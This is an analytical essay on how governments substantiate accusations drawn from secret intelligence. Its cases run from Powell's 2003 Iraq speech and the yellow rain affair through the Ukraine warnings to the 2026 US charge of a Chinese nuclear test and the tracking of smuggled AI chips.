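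The word "most" was misleading too. Four American agencies had weighed all the types of evidence about the tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were for centrifuges, while the State Department's analysts and the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably were not. The majority came from adding two agencies whose main job was to collect intelligence. An unclassified CIA paper published in October 2002 mentioned that some specialists disagreed but did not identify them. Officials later said they kept disputes between agencies out of public papers because Iraq might learn which cover story sounded plausible. But by the time Powell spoke, Iraq was already saying that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA paper also dropped "we judge" from several sentences, which turned estimates into statements of fact, and left out an admission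 that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

People with security clearances did check Powell's speech. On 31 January State Department analysts objected to 38 claims in a draft, and the drafters removed or altered 28 of them. The analysts thought it "highly questionable" that Iraqi agents were driving incriminating files around in cars, and "not credible" that intelligence officers could pose as weapons scientists in front of inspectors. Powell included versions of both claims in his speech to the Council. The analysts did not challenge the claim about mobile laboratories, because they had not heard about the doubts over Curveball.

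Powell was right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit set by an earlier resolution. According to the commission, this was just about the only thing American intelligence had got right. Inspectors could also test this claim using Iraq's own data and the missiles.

The speech did not win over the governments that most needed persuading. RFE/RL (2003) reported that day that China, Russia and France still wanted a political settlement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, published an assessment that called the case "powerful, but partial and incomplete" and accepted the evidence that Iraq had cleared sites before inspections. Aldouri (2003), Iraq's ambassador to the UN, sent the Council a written reply from his foreign minister two weeks after the speech. Council members could only compare one government's word with another's about the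 informants.

### Yellow rain

Twenty years earlier, the United States made a charge that outsiders could partly test, because some of the evidence was physical material on leaves. Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin on 13 September 1981 that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said that samples from South-East Asia contained mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. Jonathan Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, explains that the charge implied Soviet violations of two treaties, the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using chemical and biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

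Many witnesses were Hmong refugees from Laos, whose people had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War. They described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and people then vomiting, bleeding and sometimes dying. Refugees and Cambodian soldiers handed in leaves with yellow spots, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, a family of mould toxins, in some samples. American officials also cited defectors, satellite pictures and intercepts that they would not release. In February 1982 the intelligence agencies admitted that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

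By then a scientist at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, had examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials proposed that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the toxins into victims' lungs, and one called the result "a very clever, clever mixture". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, assembled specialists who doubted this. The pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia, no two spots contained the same mixture, and the grains were hollow, as if something had digested them. Thomas Seeley, who studied bees at Yale, recognised the description as bee droppings. In Thailand in March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes.

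Other laboratories also failed to confirm the toxin results. In *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008), Meselson and Robinson report that a U.S. Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either, and the British tests included portions of samples that Minnesota had called positive. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down in storage, and a Navy researcher did find that they disappeared from the surface of leaves in less than a week. But the sample with Minnesota's highest reading had arrived there seven months after the alleged attack. If the toxins decay as fast in stored pollen as on leaves, that sample should have contained none.

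The fullest recent defence of the charge is Katz and Singer's 2007 paper, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, for which they analysed 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents and interviewed 48 people. They concluded that the evidence strongly supports the use of some chemical or biological weapon in South-East Asia and Afghanistan, but stopped short of a definitive judgement. They found that patients' symptoms suggested mass poisoning, and that from 1979 to 1982 refugees' reports fitted other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 per cent of the time. This falls well short of Haig's claim that there was military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. Katz and Singer scored each type of evidence for reliability and acknowledged that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the result.

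The two sides even disagree about basic laboratory records. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal report from 1987 in which 24 of 146 controls, people who had not claimed to be victims, tested positive for the toxins. Katz and Singer write that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control was negative. The matching totals suggest that both accounts may describe largely the same people, called controls in one and victims in the other. If they were controls, their positive tests are not evidence of an attack. The government could have published the records without names in 1982, when somebody could still have checked who these people were.

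The yellow spots were almost certainly bee droppings. The use of some other chemical is harder to exclude. Tucker points out that bees do not explain why the reports came from areas where communist forces were fighting rebels, while Meselson and Robinson attribute the remaining symptoms to disease, battle injuries and riot-control gas. The bee theory never covered Afghanistan, but Robert Gates, as the nominee to lead the CIA, told senators in 1991 that the agency's charge there had been false.

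Secrecy prolonged the American error. In November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense departments began interviewing refugees in Thailand again. One man who had claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes" admitted that he had only heard about them. After two years the team told Washington that its information was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this, and outsiders learned of it through Freedom of Information requests. Meanwhile the accusation stayed in the president's reports to Congress on Soviet violations, including the one for 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987).

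Officials answered their critics by stressing that they had further secret evidence. SIPRI's 1986 yearbook replied that "it would be wrong to pay any attention to statements of this kind". Allied support was no better guide to whether the charge was true. Fourteen countries investigated, but only Britain, Canada and France publicly backed the charge, and Britain did so in December 1982, eleven months after its own scientists had found the pollen.

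### The warnings about Ukraine

The American and British disclosures of 2021 and 2022 concerned an attack that had not yet happened, so people could check them against events within months. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how they began. In October 2021 intelligence chiefs told President Joe Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. American officials privately briefed European allies in November, but the allies did not believe them. A senior intelligence official recalled the French and Germans saying that Americans always overreacted and that Russia had "too much to lose". Biden then told his staff to share more.

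For the first large release, officials found commercial satellite photographs of the same troops their own satellites had photographed. They added some details from the secret briefing and gave the package to the *Washington Post*, which published it on 3 December. Readers could check the troop build-up without learning anything about American satellites, but they could not check the claim that Russia meant to use those troops. Harrington describes this as a gap between capabilities, which are often easy to see, and intentions, which seldom are. He quotes a European diplomat who knew about the build-up in November and still saw no intention on Putin's part to attack.

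On 22 January 2022 the British Foreign Office said, without publishing supporting evidence, that Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as the head of a puppet government in Kyiv. On 3 February American officials said that Russia planned to film a staged attack, with fake victims, as a pretext for war. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, for evidence, Price repeated the allegation.

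The procedure for clearing releases developed as requests multiplied. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, decided which secrets to propose for release, and by his aides' account approved about two-thirds of the ideas that reached him. His staff then sent the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a form with the source, the reason for release and the exact public wording, which the office settled with the agency that had collected the information. Sullivan said intelligence professionals had the final decision. The White House learned to ask for single facts or maps instead of whole reports, which made sources easier to protect.

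It also limited requests to judgements that analysts held with high confidence. That rule would have stopped Powell's nuclear charge, since the agencies had concluded only with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The rule gives less protection when analysts are confident and wrong.

Russia's invasion on 24 February confirmed the central warning and embarrassed the allies who had doubted it, but events did not confirm every detail. Russian forces never took Kyiv, so nobody can say whether Moscow would have installed Murayev. An explosion in Donetsk on 18 February, after which separatist leaders called for Russian help, resembled the predicted pretext more in purpose than in detail. Before the outcome was clear, Harrington noted that if the film never appeared, the intelligence might have been wrong, or exposure might have made the Russians drop the plan. John Kirby,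 a White House spokesman, claimed that the disclosures delayed the invasion by at least a week, but nobody can verify this without Russian records.

### Whether the public is persuaded

There is much less evidence about how ordinary people respond to disclosures than officials' enthusiasm for them would suggest. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to study "quasi-secrecy", the selective release of foreign policy secrets, for example by unnamed officials. Its author argues that such messages can increase support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Being reassured in this way is different from believing an accusation, because it does not involve judging the evidence, and a false report might be just as reassuring.

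Polls suggest that the public's response to such evidence also depends on politics. Slick, Busby and Nguyen found in *2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* that most Americans considered their intelligence agencies vital and effective, but that party preference increasingly shaped their views. These surveys cover Americans' general opinion of their own agencies, so they are weak evidence of how people in Paris or Jakarta would respond to a disclosure.

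### What can earn trust

An accuser's record matters more when listeners cannot see the evidence, and one wrong accusation can reduce their trust more than a correct one increases it. Suppose careful accusers are right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 40 per cent, and a listener thinks an accuser is equally likely to be either. One correct accusation raises the listener's estimate of the chance that the accuser is careful from 50 to 69 per cent. One wrong accusation instead lowers it from 50 to 14 per cent, and the accuser then needs three correct ones in a row to bring it back above 50. The warnings about Ukraine restored some of the trust lost over Iraq, but on these invented numbers one success would not have been enough to restore it fully.

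An accuser can build a track record only if people can later tell whether it was right. Claims about fixed properties, such as a missile's range, are easier to check than claims about plans, which the other side can change. The accuser can also divide a physical sample among several laboratories. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after finding a nerve-agent ingredient in one secretly collected soil sample. Tucker notes that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result. The attack was heavily criticized, and the factory's owner sued.

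When the evidence cannot be published or divided, somebody outside the accusing agency can examine the original. This can work quickly, as it did with documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which Powell had left out of his speech. State Department analysts had suspected since October 2002 that the documents were fake, while the CIA was slow to obtain and examine them. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Security Council that they were forgeries, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

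Outside reviewers need to see how the agency assessed its source, as well as what the source reported. The State Department analysts who corrected Powell's draft saw what Curveball had said but not what his handlers thought of him. Reviewers also have to be free to disagree publicly, which an ally that depends on the accuser's intelligence may be reluctant to do. Few people are acceptable both to the agency that holds the secret and to the governments that doubt its claims. When the United States accused China in 2026 of a secret nuclear test, sceptics could at least look for traces of the test in records that Washington did not control.

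## Can commercial satellites and public data make the case instead?

A government can sometimes use a secret source to learn where and when to look, then make its case with a record of the same event that anyone can examine, such as a commercial satellite photograph or data from a seismic station. American officials did this in late 2021 with pictures of Russian troops near Ukraine. A commercial photograph reveals nothing about the government's secret cameras, so officials don't need to sanitise it.

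An accuser who relies on public data still reveals that somebody knew where and when to look, just as inspectors do when they ask to visit a suspect building. The method also depends on luck, because a commercial or public sensor must have recorded the right spot at the right moment, and the recording must show the feature that broke the treaty. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was an easy case because it stood in the open for years. A small nuclear test deep inside a tunnel is among the hardest, since it lasts a fraction of a second and happens out of sight.

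Someone outside government also has to examine the images and data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's podcast episode *How Open-Source Intelligence Can Unlock Nuclear Secrets* (2023) features analysts from the Federation of American Scientists, the James Martin Center and Open Nuclear Network, which are among the groups that study nuclear arsenals using public material.

### The charge against China

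On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese military had hidden it by "decoupling", setting off the device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the blast reaches the rock. He also said that China was preparing tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" of TNT equivalent. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

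Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the charge "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The United States did have a use for such a finding, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 1992 law bars American underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state conducts one.

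The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States and China, which have both signed. *30 years later* (2026), by the international physicians' movement IPPNW, confirms that the treaty was still not in force that September. China's obligation is therefore limited. As a signatory, it must not undermine the treaty's object and purpose, and it has also declared a moratorium on testing. The accuser cannot demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect.

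Specialists also disagree about what the treaty forbids. Liang writes that its negotiators all understood a nuclear explosion to mean any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington research institute, write that the treaty has no agreed definition and that the zero-yield standard is largely an American position. If the test was tiny, the parties might still argue over whether it broke the treaty even after a full confession, much as they argued over the SS-19 missile.

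### A date, then a time

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs a monitoring network, although the treaty is not in force. It has certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which record ground vibrations and sound in the oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) announced that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. It added that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more.

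DiNanno had given outsiders only a date. Rodgers and Bermudez searched public earthquake databases and found one candidate, a magnitude 4.1 event at 6:38 p.m. local time. They set it aside because it was about 200 kilometres from the test site and 10 kilometres deep. The seismologist Ivan Kitov was unsure which time zone the date referred to, so he reprocessed three days of the network's data (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

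Kitov's method, waveform cross-correlation, compares the shape of new signals with those from past events in the same area. It can detect signals about ten times weaker than standard processing can. In an area about 750 kilometres across that included the test site, he found 30 small events in three days, where the official bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, which suggested mining and other industry. An analyst still had to check each one, and Kitov did not single out any as a possible test.

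On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave outsiders a more specific event to look for. He said at the Hudson Institute in Washington that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The station was about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart. Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, announced that it had also found a small signal.

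Both CTBTO statements can be true, since the organisation never said that the two events looked like a nuclear test. But the public learned of the events only after an American official had given the time to the minute. In this respect the method worked as intended. The United States supplied a time, others found the signal in records that the United States did not control, and the dispute moved from whether anything had happened to what had happened.

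### Earthquake, mine or bomb?

An explosion pushes outward in all directions and sends out strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce much stronger shear waves than an explosion does. These shear waves move the ground from side to side. Dengler (2026) recalls in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* that most students in her introductory course could tell the two recordings apart, but the task becomes harder as events get smaller.

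NORSAR found that the compressional waves of the 9:18 event were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be after an explosion. But an earthquake sends out its waves unevenly, so stations in some directions can receive little shear energy from it. Several stations on different sides would distinguish an earthquake from an explosion. NORSAR had only a weak signal from one good station, so it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Yeaw, however, told his audience there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion.

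A larger event near the test site on 27 February 2022, of magnitude 4.8, left a fuller record. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the ground motion, so this event shook the ground about 110 times as strongly as the one in 2020. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared recordings from central Asia with older ones and found that the new recordings resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

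Even if seismologists could show that the 2020 event was an explosion, they would not know whether it was nuclear. A chemical charge also pushes outward, and the signal at a station 720 kilometres away depends mainly on how hard the blast pushed the rock. Yeaw himself said that the signal fitted either 10 tons of nuclear yield or 5 tons of conventional explosive, according to Ford's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026). He ruled out mining blasts, but explosives have other uses at a test site. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, suggests that the event could have been a large conventional detonation or a permitted experiment that stops short of a chain reaction.

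Radioactive gas or dust would show that the event was nuclear, because only a nuclear explosion produces fresh fission products. Kitov notes that such material can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, though thick salt may seal it in. The CTBTO's statements mention no radioactive traces. Inspectors have no right to visit the site to look for them, and nearly six years had passed by the time the United States made its charge.

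### Ten tons or seven hundred

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with a rule of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield).

One version of the formula, fitted to large Soviet tests in hard rock, uses 4.45 for a and 0.75 for b, with the yield in thousands of tons. A magnitude of 2.75 then gives about 5 tons. Small blasts may follow a steeper line, and setting b to 1 gives 20 tons. Yeaw's figure of 10 tons lies between the two. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, put the yield at perhaps tens of tons in an interview reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026).

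All these figures assume that the device sat in solid rock. If it hung in a large cavity, most of its energy went into compressing and heating the gas, which weakened the signal. The reduction depends on the cavity's shape and the material around it. Liang gives reduction factors from a 2012 report by the American National Academy of Sciences, and Kitov adds one for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

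| Where the device sat | How many times weaker the signal | Yield behind a 10-ton signal |
|---|---|---|
| In solid rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| In a long, tunnel-like cavity (Kitov) | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| In a large cavity in rock (Liang) | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| In a large cavity in salt (Liang) | 70 | 700 tons |

Analysts disagree about which row applies to the test site. Rodgers and Bermudez write that it is built into a salt lake and therefore suits decoupling, while Liang points out that China's past tests there took place in granite or other rock.

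*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German research institute SWP, uses the yield in the third row. It argues that 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. But the yield was that large only if China used a cavity, and the main reason to think it did is the accusation itself. Without a cavity, 5 tons of ordinary explosive would account for the same signal.

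SWP also treats the second signal, twelve seconds after the first, as a sign that the cavity collapsed. *Can it Be An Earthquake?* (Stone, 2026), an extract from an article in *Science*, mentions a collapse or a pair of earthquakes as possible explanations. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse would occur at the site of the blast. Locations for such weak events can be far off, so the coordinates do not exclude a collapse. However, a cavity that muffles a blast well has walls that largely withstand it, which makes an immediate collapse less likely. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion".

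### Two photographs, 91 days apart

Rodgers and Bermudez had trouble finding images for *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Commercial companies take their sharpest images mostly where customers request them, and few people were requesting images of Lop Nur in the spring of 2020. The two analysts bought images dated 26 March and 25 June from Vantor, an American company. These showed the northern tunnel area, including Tunnel 5, where other analysts had noticed activity since 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change between the two dates.

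They concluded that the pictures neither supported nor disproved the charge. China might have used another part of the very large site, or tested in that tunnel without leaving a mark on the surface. The second picture was taken three days after the alleged test, so it could show only traces that lasted at least that long. If preparations had been visible for a week at some random point between the two dates, a picture taken on any one day would have had roughly a one-in-thirteen chance of showing them.

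More frequent pictures would help, but crews on the ground can plan around the passes, as India's engineers reportedly did before the 1998 tests. Many commercial satellites make this planning easier because they cross a given place at about the same hour each day to keep the light similar between pictures. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud, and a larger fleet leaves shorter gaps, but none of these satellites can photograph activity inside a mountain.

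Satellite images have been more useful for showing activity at the site. Renny Babiarz, a professional imagery analyst, told Stone that two shafts dug in the past few years were "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment described new housing, larger equipment areas and at least one new tunnel. This construction is evidence of what China could do there, and much of it came after June 2020. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

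### What the seismic record could not supply

A seismograph cannot show what yields China planned, so the phrase "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" must draw on another source. The wording suggests a document, an intercept or a person. Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's post in Trump's first term and had named Russia's 9M729 missile in 2017, says the assessment obviously draws on undisclosed intelligence. Brumfiel asked Yeaw whether the United States had more than the seismic readings, and Yeaw declined to answer.

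Outsiders could therefore check the claim that something happened at 9:18, but not the claim that China intended a nuclear test. Revealing the claim about intent probably also put sources at greater risk, because Chinese security officers could ask who knew the planned yields. KRDO reported that a former senior official told CNN the government had declassified the information about the 2020 test. Neither he nor the government explained why it had become safe to release.

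How much the signal proves depends on whether American analysts found it before or after other evidence pointed to 22 June. Kitov's 30 events in three days amount to ten a day across his whole area. If one of those ten occurs near the test site each day, and one small event in twenty looks like an explosion when a single station records it, a search through a full year of data would turn up about 18 suspicious events. If analysts found the signal first and then built a case around it, it proves little. If an informant or an intercept had already pointed to 22 June, the chance of finding such a signal on that day by accident would be only about 5 per cent. American officials have not said which came first.

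Earlier American reports are inconclusive. In 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not declare a violation. Its June 2020 report, drafted before 22 June, raised concerns about explosive containment chambers and extensive digging at Lop Nur. Ford, who helped prepare it, writes that his office had permission to publish only those sentences and that a classified annex contained more. By April 2025 the department's annual report no longer mentioned the subject, according to the defence news site TWZ.

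Rodgers and Bermudez suggest one reason the language became firmer in 2026. Between 2021 and 2023, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to recognise hidden nuclear tests, and the results may have helped analysts reinterpret older data. The United States carried out another such experiment on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that it imitated a decoupled test, the kind China is accused of conducting. Better recognition would help analysts with future events, but they would still have data from only the same stations for the 2020 event.

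Assessments of the claims vary with how much each analyst trusts the undisclosed evidence. Ford finds the claims "highly credible". Zhao takes them seriously because secret analysis may support them and because the site is so active. Experts consulted for *U.S. offers more details on claim China conducted secret nuclear weapons test* (Taylor and Cadell, 2026) thought seismic data alone were unlikely to yield a conclusive finding, but they could not rule out classified evidence, such as radioactive traces or an informant's report. SWP called the evidence inconclusive but advised Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously. When PISM wrote in mid-February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. PISM also recalled that in 1997 the CIA had mistaken an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test.

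### Who can close an open source?

Public records can also clear a state. Rudaw reported that Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, rejected social media claims that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. His statement carried some authority because the CTBTO's monitoring network had detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A government that keeps its evidence secret cannot correct a false rumour as easily, particularly when the rumour serves its interests.

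This weakens governments' control over secrets. In survey experiments for *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021), the political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos found that satellite pictures released by somebody outside government can shift public opinion. The effect presumably depends on the pictures showing something, and the two images of Lop Nur gave neither Washington nor Beijing any usable evidence.

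Governments can still restrict what private companies sell. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial pictures of the country. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial imagery it had been sharing. If an accusing government relies on such companies, outsiders may doubt the pictures it lets them see or ask about the ones it withholds.

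Sensor networks depend on the states that host them. The 2020 American report accused China of frequently blocking data from the monitoring stations on its own soil, and DiNanno repeated in Geneva that Beijing had interfered with seismic monitoring, according to Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*. China could not switch off a station in Kazakhstan, but with only that one good recording, NORSAR could not tell an explosion from an earthquake. Closer stations inside China might have settled at least that question.

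The people who interpret the data are vulnerable too. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist born in China, studied how to tell North Korean nuclear tests from earthquakes. His work used public Chinese data and was openly published, and the State Department and the Air Force helped fund it. Chinese officers arrested him at Beijing airport on 5 November 2024 and later charged him with espionage. In July 2026 Landay of Reuters reported that Chen was still awaiting trial. The office of Senator Markey, who represents Chen's home state, says Chen never held a security clearance.

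Chen's wife says that officials have questioned him more than a hundred times about the North Korean research. Eric Lebson, a former American official advising the family, believes that China wants to use his expertise to hide its own tests better. China has not confirmed this, and Chen was arrested 15 months before the American accusation. Chinese engineers could have studied his published papers online without detaining him, so interrogators could gain only what he had not published.

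## What would publishing chip-tracking intelligence give away?

The seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 event automatically, as it does all nearby ground shaking. No public network automatically tracks AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. A government that wants to know where the chips are must collect the information in secret or get it from the companies that make, sell and ship them.

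The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, needs a Commerce Department licence to ship them to Chinese customers. This keeps the vast majority of its data centre products out of the country, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). China never agreed to these rules, so a Chinese company that obtains restricted chips may break American law without its government breaking a treaty. An accusation therefore mainly has to persuade Congress, the sellers and the countries the chips pass through.

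Cankaya (2026) mentions in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* that the leading AI powers could settle on "red lines" that neither should cross. If those red lines limited computing power, checking compliance would require much of the same chip-tracking intelligence.

### How a state finds the chips

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said this happened after computer manufacturers had built the chips into systems for data centres and cloud providers. Each stage of the supply chain leaves different traces. The response times in the table are rough estimates.

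| Source | What publication would reveal | How fast the other side could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers hidden in shipments | Which shipment agents suspected and where they hid the device | Hours, by searching the crate and the servers |
| Customs and sales records | Which buyer, reseller or route looked suspicious | Weeks, by setting up a new front company |
| Informants | Facts that only a few people knew | Days, by questioning those people |
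| Intercepts | Which telephone, account or app the state could read | Hours, by switching to another |
| Location checks built into chips | Which chips still report, and roughly from where | Hours to disconnect a chip, much longer to fake its answer |
| Satellite imagery of data centres | Which building the state was watching, and how sharp its pictures are | Days to cover outdoor equipment, months or years to move the site |

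Informants face the greatest danger. If five people know which chips are in a particular hall, and a government publishes both the type of chip and the hall, the owner has only five people to question. Publishing intercepts can reveal to the target that its messages are being read, as happened when Baldwin read Soviet telegrams to Parliament in 1927.

Records are safer to publish because many clerks, shippers and banks handle them. But naming a front company makes it useless to the investigators as well as to the smugglers, who can register another one.

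### The disclosure of August 2025

On 13 August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China (full text in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). The government had not announced the tactic. Two people with direct knowledge of it spoke anonymously, and five others in the supply chain for AI servers, the computers that hold the chips, said they knew about it too.

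Agents put the trackers only in shipments under investigation, usually hiding them in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the shipping boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and others inside the servers. Some of the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone. Reuters could not find out how often agents used trackers or when the practice began.

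Smugglers already knew to look for trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro machines. Earlier that month, American prosecutors had charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars. An affidavit in the case described a text message to one of them, Yang Shiwei, about servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips. "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it," the sender wrote.

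Anyone who read old court decisions could have known much earlier that agents put trackers in shipments. One decision described how customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport in 1985 and put a tracking device in it. The useful secret was therefore which shipments had trackers and where agents had put them. The article gave experienced smugglers little help, but a beginner could learn from it that removing the device on the box was not enough. Smugglers could also learn that a tracker meant agents were already investigating that shipment.

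The disclosure may have hurt Nvidia more than it hurt the investigators. In July, China's cyberspace regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that its chips contained "backdoors" for remote access or control, which Nvidia denied. After the Reuters report, it had to issue another denial. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) quotes it: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." The Reuters report did not contradict this, because its sources did not know who had installed the trackers. But a Chinese buyer who already distrusted Nvidia would probably not have cared who installed them.

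### If smugglers find most of the trackers

Suppose smugglers send 100 shipments to China in a year, agents have hidden trackers in 10 of them, and a tracker always exposes the shipment unless someone removes it. Agents then catch 10 diversions. If smugglers start searching and find and remove eight out of every ten trackers, agents catch only 2. To get back to 10, agents would have to put trackers in half of the shipments.

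The effect on a large smuggling ring depends on how many chances agents get to catch it. A ring that sends 20 shipments gives itself away at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

before the searches begin, and 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 per cent, afterwards. One exposed shipment can lead agents to the buyers, the bank accounts and the people involved, so this fall matters more than the number of crates lost.

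Publication causes only part of such a fall if smugglers were already searching for trackers. If they were finding half the trackers before the article appeared, agents were catching 5 shipments in 100. The article reduces that to 2 in 100, and the chance of exposing the ring at least once falls from 64 to 33 per cent.

Trackers are useful even if smugglers find them. To find eight trackers hidden among 100 shipments, smugglers have to open all 100, which takes time and risks damaging the servers. If a tracker stops transmitting in a warehouse in Malaysia, agents still learn the warehouse's address, although they can no longer prove that the servers went on to China.

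### Accusations against Chinese developers

In 2026 American officials publicly accused two Chinese AI developers of using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. On 23 February a senior Trump administration official anonymously told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on them. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Arab News reported that DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters.

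The official named a company, a type of chip and a region. The public could not check these details, but DeepSeek could, and it could also ask who had known them. The official also predicted that the company would remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model. Even if DeepSeek had not planned to do this, it now knew that Washington would be looking for those traces.

President Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but when the US accused DeepSeek, his administration had not yet decided whether the company could buy it. The official declined to say how the accusation would affect that decision, Deccan Herald reported. An unnamed State Department official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to obtain the H100, an older restricted chip, according to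 Asia Times.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the second accusation in a July 2026 post on X. He wrote that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, had acquired servers with GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and had used GB300s in Thailand. He said it had "likely" used them to train its models. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), he named no supplier, building or date. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

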